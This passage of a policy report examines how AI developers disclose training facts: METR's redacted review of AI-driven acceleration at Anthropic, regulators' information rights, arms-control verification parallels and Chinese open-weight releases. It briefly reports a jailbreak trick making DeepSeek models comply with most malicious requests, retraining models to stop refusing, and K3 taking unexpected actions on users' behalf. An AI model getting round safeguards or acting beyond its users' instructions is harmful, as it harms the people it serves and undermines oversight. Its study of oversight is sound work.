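All of this depends on honest reporting. OpenAI's test code is private, so readers cannot repeat the measurement. But OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test, which suggests that a trusted outsider could check such scores by keeping a secret test set and running every developer's base model on it, without publishing the models or the test.

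### The cost of sharing

The release supports Nathan Calvin's argument that developers can share such figures without serious harm to themselves. But OpenAI was in a good position to publish because its scores had just improved sharply, and a company whose progress had stalled would risk more by publishing.

Microsoft's decision is better evidence on that point because its model scored worse than OpenAI's best. But Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, is its main cloud partner and holds a licence to its technology until 2032, so it had less to fear from the comparison than an independent rival would.

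Calvin suspects, without inside knowledge, that similar numbers for Anthropic appear in the unredacted version of METR's review of the company. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other developers would follow OpenAI. At the end of November, Mowshowitz was still urging Anthropic and Google to do so. He would accept scores even if outsiders could compare them only with those of the same company's earlier models.

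## Outside reviewers and regulators who see what the public does not

Some outsiders see facts that developers withhold from the public. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records, including figures on training compute. The European Union's AI Office can demand the parameter count and training compute of any large model sold in Europe.

An outsider with this kind of access could notice a breach of a red line even if the developer published nothing. The public would still depend on the developer to let reviewers in, show them the right records and leave them free to speak. Anthropic invited METR in, but before the results came out, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

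### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI. A large speed-up could make dangerous abilities appear suddenly, before anyone had prepared for them. METR worked on this from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The team was small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts it at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, so the whole review took about half a year of one person's work. But they saw far more than outsiders usually do. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data, which included:

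- test scores for models that Anthropic had not released
- the history of its efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents over time
- internal surveys on how much AI helped each team
- about 15 interviews with key staff

The third item is what someone checking a compute ceiling would most want, and Anthropic's accounts do not reveal it.

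Even METR did not see everything. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

### What METR found

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

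The figure depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower result. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its staff disagreed.

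METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Bot Mutiny's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, with other causes playing a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and that share is right, Anthropic would still be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the company's best internal model thought, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR found such answers hard to interpret. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish, so the company as a whole speeds up much less.

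METR also said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders had no good way to establish this about Anthropic's training. But the statement covers only the change in the growth rate. Anthropic's compute could have kept growing quickly at its old rate, and the statement does not reveal how much compute any one model took.

The review is also relevant to the proposed red line against AI that significantly improves itself without human authorisation. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. That suggests Anthropic had not crossed the line in October 2026, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no shortage of compute, data or new methods that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in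 this finding because its view of these limits had changed several times as it learned more.

### The unreleased models

METR disclosed three recent unreleased Anthropic models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. METR also listed an older model as "Unreleased 2022".

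thezvi notes that adding these recent internal models raised the main estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its usual pace.

Specialists had also underestimated the speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Outsiders who rely on released models can therefore be wrong about how fast a company is progressing, even when they study it closely.

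The code names and dates show that Anthropic completed several training runs within about four months, but not how large the runs were or whether Anthropic built the later models by continuing to train the earlier ones. They are therefore not enough on their own to establish a compute ceiling.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed information and whether any findings depended heavily on it.

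METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than it thinks ideal, because they cannot weigh the hidden evidence themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere. Much of that evidence could support more than one interpretation, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Mowshowitz reads the public report as only the part of a stronger case that METR was allowed to make. He may be right, but readers cannot check this without seeing the hidden evidence.

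Redactions mattered much less in an earlier review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The difference probably comes from the subjects of the reviews. The earlier review was about whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. A company can let a reviewer describe how an agent misbehaved without revealing how it trained the agent. The evidence about acceleration was mostly about how to make training work better, which is what a rival would most like to know.

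### McCandlish's defence and the critics

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap" for speeding up their own work. He said this would increase the dangers METR had warned about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement.

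This argument is a good one for some of the evidence. If a particular way of using AI agents has doubled Anthropic's pace, a competitor that learned of it from METR's warning could copy it within months, adding to the acceleration METR was warning about.

Critics have mostly asked for someone else to see the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of having the review at all. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Legislators could examine the evidence without giving it to competitors, provided they kept it secret.

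*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism by comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speed-up was just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible.

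The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The concern about giving competitors a roadmap cannot justify the public wording, because no competitor could copy a method from the words "roughly two".

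METR said openly that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' work and Anthropic's safety policy, saying it looked to her as if Anthropic had already passed the point the policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

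This is the best evidence so far that confidential review can correct what a developer tells the public. Readers of the public August report would have thought the factor of two was still some way off. The correction came about three months later, only because Anthropic had let METR read the private version.

McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress, including where it stood against its safety policy. Anthropic does not seem to have published one by the end of November 2026.

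### The same problem in arms control

Governments have met this problem before. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe it in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rival states could usually save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman mainly blame monitoring. Each state has to see enough of the other's military to be sure that it is keeping the agreement, but what it sees may also help it to attack. A deal is possible only when this condition holds:

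openness needed to detect cheating ≤ openness each side can safely allow

If inspectors need to see more than a state can safely show them, both sides keep arming. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Inspections can fail even when a state has largely complied, as they did in Iraq. United Nations inspectors looking for hidden weapons had to investigate the security services suspected of hiding them, and those services also protected Saddam Hussein. In January 1999, after Iraq had stopped cooperating, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the same services. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared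 chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had refused the access that could have cleared it, partly because it feared what else the inspectors would learn.

AI developers face a milder version of this problem. An inspector checking a limit on training compute would want to see the training logs, which record how many chips ran and for how long. They may also show the model's design, which runs failed and how engineers fixed them. Even a company well below the limit could therefore have good reason to keep its logs from a competitor's engineers.

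### How far a confidential reviewer solves it

A reviewer who does not build AI can look at the logs without gaining a commercial advantage, and a contract can forbid the reviewer from sharing the details. The developer can then safely show much more than it could show a rival, which makes a deal easier to reach. The remaining risk is a leak, because each additional reviewer could be hacked, bribed or hired by a competitor.

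Outside review works best when both sides trust the reviewer. American companies could probably agree on a few organisations. The United States and China would find it much harder, because neither would readily accept a reviewer that the other government could pressure. Chinese officials, for example, have little reason to trust the findings of a nonprofit based in Berkeley.

Arms-control negotiators have also limited what inspectors see. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' shape. In a project that began in 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to measure plutonium from weapons without showing anyone the readings. The equipment displayed only a green or red light, depending on whether the material met agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass.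 The three parties never put it into routine use, but the project showed that inspectors could get a useful answer without seeing secret data.

Confidential outside review would work well for checking a limit on training compute. METR could report that none of Anthropic's training runs had exceeded 10^27 FLOP, and the public would not need to see the logs unless it doubted METR's honesty or its access.

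Self-improvement is much less suited to confidential review than compute is, because it can't be judged by a single measurement. METR had to combine test scores, surveys and interviews, and its staff came to different conclusions from the same material. Readers who see only the verdict therefore miss much more than they would if the question were about compute. So the redactions in the METR review are a poor guide to how well confidential review would work for a simple numerical limit.

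### What the reviewers still lack

METR had access to Anthropic only because the company chose to invite it. A developer running a forbidden project would have good reason to refuse outside reviewers, or to classify the project as too sensitive to show them. To find such a project, a reviewer would need a legal right to see the records the company least wants to share.

Anthropic has since made its reviewers' access more regular. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. McCandlish says the review of acceleration began earlier and was separate from this programme.

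Reviewers who stay inside a company are harder to work around than reviewers who visit for eleven weeks, because managers cannot postpone a suspicious project until they leave. Anthropic presents the programme as an alternative to publication. It says it cannot share everything relevant to safety, and gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information. Outsiders checking whether a company had stayed under a compute ceiling would therefore depend heavily on the reviewers.

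The arrangement is still voluntary. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but it is not legally enforceable either.

METR has been willing to disagree in public. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It published its original review alongside an updated one, explained how they differed, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

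A reviewer who reported a breach might have to prove it. If Anthropic denied the charge and redacted the supporting evidence, the public would have only the two organisations' conflicting claims to go on. A workable agreement would bar the developer from redacting the finding and let the reviewer give the full evidence to a regulator, who could act on it while keeping the company's methods secret.

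Developers may not accept such terms. To its credit, Anthropic allowed METR to publish an alarming result shortly before its share listing, but investors may well like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. The finding that Anthropic had understated its progress is better evidence that METR can publish results the company dislikes, though neither finding involved an accusation that Anthropic had broken a law.

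Money is the most obvious threat to a reviewer's independence, and METR has mostly avoided it. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Featured Research* reports that it also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so it has a role outside the companies. But METR needs the companies' consent to review unreleased models. It would know when writing a harsh review that a company that disliked it could choose a more lenient reviewer next time.

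Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a difficult case because it announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 and sells services that use Claude. Accenture is so large that Anthropic probably accounts for a small part of its income, but it still has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation that METR does not have. A law could reduce the problem by having a regulator choose the reviewer and charge the developer for the review.

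### What regulators receive

Unlike private reviewers, regulators can have the legal power to force a company to answer. How much they learn about training varies a great deal. The table compares what developers must provide under the EU's AI Act and two California laws, SB 53 on frontier models and AB 2013 on training data.

| Training fact | EU's AI Office | California's government | The public |
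|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | On request, plus a notice when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP | Not required | Not required |
| Parameters and architecture | On request | Not required | Not required |
| Training method | On request | Not required | Not required |
| Training data | Types, sources, amount and filtering, on request | No confidential filing | Summaries under the AI Act and AB 2013 |

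Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep a technical file that includes the number of parameters, the main design choices, the training time and the compute used. The AI Office can ask for the file, but developers do not have to send it automatically. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Officials must protect trade secrets in what they receive.

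The AI Office therefore has a legal right to the facts that outsiders have been trying to estimate. If it asked OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra's training compute, it should get the actual number instead of a guess based on the type of GPU. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

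The EU allows large training runs, but a model that reaches 10^25 FLOP brings its developer extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. If a government did adopt a ceiling on training compute, officials could easily use the notices to check compliance, at least for models that developers declare.

The public could also learn a little from this process, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk. A model will usually be listed because training it took at least 10^25 FLOP, so its listing would suggest a lower bound on its compute. The bound would not be certain, because the Commission can also list models for other reasons.

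The AI Act is less clear about models that a company never releases. Its duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the European market. The preamble says that they should not apply to some models used purely for internal work, but also that models with systemic risk should always be covered. A developer could use this ambiguity to argue that it need not report a model like Anthropic's Model 4 before release.

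California's SB 53 deals with internal models more directly, but it requires developers to report on risk rather than training. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They do not have to say how much compute a model took, so an official might learn that a company considers an unreleased model safe without learning how large it is.

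SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full version for five years. This is similar to METR's arrangement with Anthropic, except that the company must explain the redactions and an investigator can later ask for the original. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer.

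The US government briefly had a stronger right to information about training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. An American developer that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and used it only for internal research would now have no clear duty to tell any government how large the run was.

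## Chinese open-weight developers: what their openness shows and what it leaves out

China's best-known AI developers still publish much of what American frontier developers now withhold. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, releases its models with open weights and discloses their size, design and number of training tokens. Outsiders can therefore calculate a DeepSeek model's training compute, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-6 Astra.

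DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals disclose far less about where their training data came from and what harm their models could do. Their openness would help someone enforce a compute ceiling or a ban on a particular design, but would be less help in enforcing the other proposed red lines.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3's numbers

DeepSeek-V3 is the best model to check because DeepSeek published enough to calculate its training compute in two ways. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips to comply with US export controls.

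DeepSeek described the model's design in enough detail for readers to calculate its parameter count. Of the 61 layers, 58 contain experts, which are small networks that the model chooses among for each token. Each of these layers has 257 experts, and each expert has three grids of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, for a total of 44 million parameters. The experts therefore have 656 billion parameters together, 98% of the stated total. Most of the remaining parameters are in attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with each other.

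The usual rule gives the training compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives a count of about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. That brings the total to 3.70 × 10^24 operations. The difference is probably mostly due to attention, the computation that compares tokens with one another, which the rule leaves out.

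The second calculation starts from the 2.664 million chip hours that DeepSeek reported for pretraining. Zhao and colleagues' utilisation figures imply a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second per chip.

1. 2.664 million hours × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10^9 chip seconds
2. 9.59 × 10^9 × 989 trillion = 9.48 × 10^24 FLOP at top speed
3. 3.29 ÷ 9.48 = 35% utilisation by the rule, or 39% by DeepSeek's own count

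Both results fall within the 30–50% typical of large runs, and Zhao and colleagues reported 38.9%. They also reported a pace of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that pace the run would have lasted 54 days and used 2.67 million chip hours, which again matches.

An outsider who had only the chip hours could still have overestimated the compute. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which in theory doubles the chips' speed. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of that higher speed would give 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than double the real figure.

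DeepSeek's breakdown of chip hours also shows where the rule of six fails. After the main run, DeepSeek trained V3 on longer passages so it could handle more text at once. This stage took 119,000 chip hours and, based on the batch sizes in the report, covered about 126 billion tokens. The rule counts every token equally, but this stage took five times as many chip hours per token as the main run. A developer that trained mostly on long documents could therefore use far more compute than the rule would give.

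By either count, V3's final training run exceeded the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty more than threefold but stayed well below the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. DeepSeek's totals, including the widely quoted cost of $5.576 million (assuming $2 per chip hour), exclude earlier research and trials. If development took four times as much compute as the final run, the upper end of Cottier and colleagues' range, the whole project would have passed 10^25. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the outputs of one of its reasoning models, so a limit that counted a teacher model's compute would also require compute figures for that model.

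As with GPT-3, consistent numbers don't prove that the developer reported them honestly. But open weights make lying harder, because anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded file.

### The Nature paper on R1

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and described R1 in a preprint in January 2025. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek disclosed for the first time in the supplementary material that training R1 had cost $294,000, in addition to about $6 million for the base model.

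At $2 an hour, $294,000 would pay for 147,000 chip hours. If the chips ran at 20% of top speed, the highest rate Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, they would have done about 10^23 operations, or 3% of V3's pretraining. So in early 2025 a developer could turn an ordinary model into a strong reasoning model without noticeably increasing the model's total compute. No American frontier developer had published a comparable figure for its reasoning models.

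The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that Nature described R1 as the first major language model to go through formal peer review. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, welcomed the precedent and told Nature that unless developers normally share much of the process, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not."

Peer review did not get DeepSeek to disclose everything about R1. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a Springer Nature site, introduces a commentary on the R1 study. The commentary objects that DeepSeek disclosed too little about the training data, that others would struggle to reproduce the work, and that the safety evaluations were limited.

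### What the newer releases disclose

DeepSeek's closest Chinese counterpart is Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. The table compares the two companies' main releases. A dash means the fact is in neither the launch post nor the released configuration, the file that sets out a model's design.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Compute by the rule | Training data | Safety tests |
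|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Broad kinds | No section in the report |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Broad kinds | Red-team tests |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Broad kinds | No section in the report |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Broad kinds | No section in the report |
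| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | — | — | — | — |

Other Chinese developers have also published the active parameter and training token counts used to estimate training compute. Alibaba reported 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens for the largest open Qwen3 model, and Zhipu reported 40 billion and 28.5 trillion for GLM-5. Training compute therefore works out to about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the Qwen3 model and 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP for GLM-5.

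*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts V4-Pro, DeepSeek's largest model, just 3% below 10^25 FLOP, the level at which a developer must notify the European Commission. Whether V4-Pro stayed below that level depends on what a regulator counts. If comparing tokens added as much computation as it did for V3, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It may have added less, because V4 uses a compressed and partial record of earlier text. But DeepSeek trained the model on passages of up to a million tokens. It also trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, before combining them into one model, and the rule covers none of that.

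Outsiders could settle the question more easily if they knew how many chip hours V4's training took. DeepSeek's V3 report gives this figure in its abstract, but the V4 report doesn't give it in either the abstract or the description of the training setup.

DeepSeek is unusually open about what went wrong in training V4, and it published the kind of fixes that most American frontier developers keep secret. The model's error jumped suddenly during training, and the jumps came back after engineers returned to an earlier saved version. DeepSeek described two remedies and admitted that it did not fully understand why they worked. One uses a slightly older copy of the model to choose experts, which slows training by about 20% while it is switched on. The other, for which DeepSeek cites OpenAI, caps extreme values inside the network.

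Moonshot disclosed less when it launched K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the total parameter count and says that the model uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, but it doesn't give the number of active parameters. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*, an article written before the weights came out, estimated that number at 50 billion. Moonshot released the weights eleven days after the launch. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models gain access to earlier text, gives the active count as 104 billion. With the earlier estimate, the compute rule would have given a result too low by a factor of two.

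With the correct count, outsiders can calculate that K3's training compute passed 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used more than 16 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for the previous model, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on twice that many, so K3 very probably passed 10^25 FLOP.

Moonshot also released a good deal of code. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot released a detailed technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure with the weights. *Kimi K3*, an unofficial set of research notes on Hugging Face, lists six code repositories, including the software that runs the isolated environments in which K3 practised tasks during reinforcement learning.

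According to the notes, the code has standard open-source licences, while the weights have a more restrictive one. Lv calls the weights' licence a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, and SemiAnalysis points out that K3's model card lists it as "other".

### What the weights let outsiders check

A developer that releases usable weights must also reveal the architecture, because people need to know it to run the model. K3's configuration shows 93 layers, of which 69 keep a running summary of earlier text and 24 have access to the whole text. If K3 used recurrent depth, passing each token through the same layers several times as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does, the code for running it would have to include that loop. Outsiders could therefore enforce a ban on recurrent depth against any open-weight model without the developer's help.

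DeepSeek reported bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for V3's base model in December 2024, nearly two years before OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures. On the Pile, a public collection of text, V3 scored 0.548 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.542, where lower is better. V3's training is estimated to have taken less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama's. DeepSeek stood to benefit from a favorable comparison, and either model could have seen some of the test text in training. But both developers released their weights, so anyone can repeat the measurement on new text, whereas readers cannot check OpenAI's figures this way.

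Outside researchers can also test open-weight models for dangerous abilities. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested several DeepSeek models and reported that the most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, but other researchers can download the models and check its results. They can also retrain a model to stop refusing requests and then test what it can do. For a closed model, they would usually need the developer's permission.

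Testing the largest models takes more equipment than most outsiders have. Zhao and colleagues noted that people could run V3 on a server costing about $10,000. But K3's weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, and Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more linked chips. Many university groups could not afford that, though a government institute could.

Weights reveal much less about training data. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that a developer used the data it disclosed and checking that it disclosed all the data it used. Researchers can sometimes do the first by testing whether the model predicts the disclosed text better than similar text it was not trained on. The second is very hard without knowing what to look for. No test of a model can show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the workers who labelled it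 earned.

Having the weights of K3 or V4 would not settle the dispute over distillation, because a model could also have learned from text written by Claude that circulates on the public web. Account records are better evidence, but only the accusers and the accused hold them.

### Open weights and low transparency scores

DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, both below the average of about 40. Stanford CRFM found that the five companies with open-weight flagship models outscored the eight with closed ones in every part of the index, but this was due to two of the five, IBM and AI21 Labs. According to Wan and colleagues, those two averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The eight closed companies averaged about 35, so the three better-known open developers disclosed slightly less on average than the closed ones.

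The scores may be a little unfair to the Chinese companies. Neither wrote its own report for the index, and companies that did usually scored higher. The American companies' lead over the others came from questions about what happens after release, such as how people use the model and who can hold the developer to account. A company whose model runs on other people's computers knows less about these things. Both Chinese companies scored points for basic facts about the model itself, while six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored none.

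The low scores still reflect real gaps. DeepSeek described V4's training data in less detail than OpenAI described GPT-3's in 2020. The V4 report mentions mathematics, code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers, but doesn't name sources or give the share of each type. The reports on V3 and V4 give scores for knowledge, reasoning and coding, but neither table of contents lists a section on whether the models could help with weapons, replicate themselves or try to evade human control.

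Moonshot included red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, in its report on K2. Its launch post for K3 gives dozens of ability scores but no safety tests. Moonshot does warn in the post of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a minor problem or an unclear instruction. It advises customers who need firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions.

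Some of the capability scores are still relevant to safety. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 36.6 on PostTrain Bench, which tests how well an AI agent can train another model, compared with 41.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses a similar task to judge whether its models are approaching dangerous levels of self-improvement. On one of the relevant skills, then, a model that anyone can download was about level with the leading closed models, and Moonshot presented this as an achievement.

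### Closed models and the Chinese state

Many of China's most powerful models have closed weights. ByteDance does not release the weights of its flagship Doubao models. Alibaba released the weights of most of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified four Chinese models that it thought took at least 10^25 FLOP to train: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Zhipu's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. All four had closed weights. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the open Qwen3 models took less compute to train, so anyone who looked only at open releases would have missed the largest known Chinese training runs.

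Parameter and token counts were sometimes public even when the weights were closed. Epoch could calculate three of those four estimates from these counts, so it rates them as high-precision. Most of its estimates for closed American models are low-precision or speculative.

The Chinese government receives some information that the public does not. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules do not apply to models that are not offered to the public in China, so they would not reveal a secret internal project.

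Official policy favours open models for now. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for supporting open-source AI. That support depends on the government's aims, and officials who promote open release to spread Chinese technology could restrict it if a model offered a military advantage.

### Why these developers publish

Open weights help a company that trails its competitors win users. R1 became the most popular open-weight model on Hugging Face, with 10.9 million downloads by September 2025. Businesses that would not send their data to a Chinese company can run its model on their own machines.

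Releasing weights also suits a company that is short of chips, because other firms can then run the model for customers. Zhao and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had designed a network for up to 16,384 chips but deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

Publishing also attracts staff. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a short-lived advantage, and that researchers are proud when others build on their work.

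Chinese developers also save effort by using each other's methods. Moonshot's K3 uses a version of the memory-saving attention that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, and DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method that Moonshot had helped adapt for large models. Sharing lets each company learn from more experiments than it could pay for itself, which matters most when American rivals have many times more chips.

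Most of these reasons would weaken if a Chinese developer took the lead. It would have less to learn from its rivals' papers and more to lose by sharing its methods. Customers would come for the best model even if they had to pay for access. Meta argued for open source while it was trying to catch up and then closed its flagship, though it had not taken the lead. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen3-Max closed is further evidence, since it held back the model it could charge most for.

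DeepSeek and Moonshot are the best evidence against a decline in openness, because both have released the weights of their strongest announced models. But neither has yet had to choose between staying open and protecting a lead. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by about three to six months, and Moonshot conceded that K3 was behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If Chinese developers led for long, they would probably not stay open, at least with their best models. The first sign might be a longer wait between a model's launch and the release of its weights.

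### Open weights from other countries

Developers outside China with similar businesses behave similarly. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it gains when more people run large models. It released the weights of Nemotron-4 340B and enough information for Epoch AI to calculate the model's training compute as 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral, a French company that sells models, withheld the weights of its flagship model in 2025, then released the weights of Mistral Large 3 that December.

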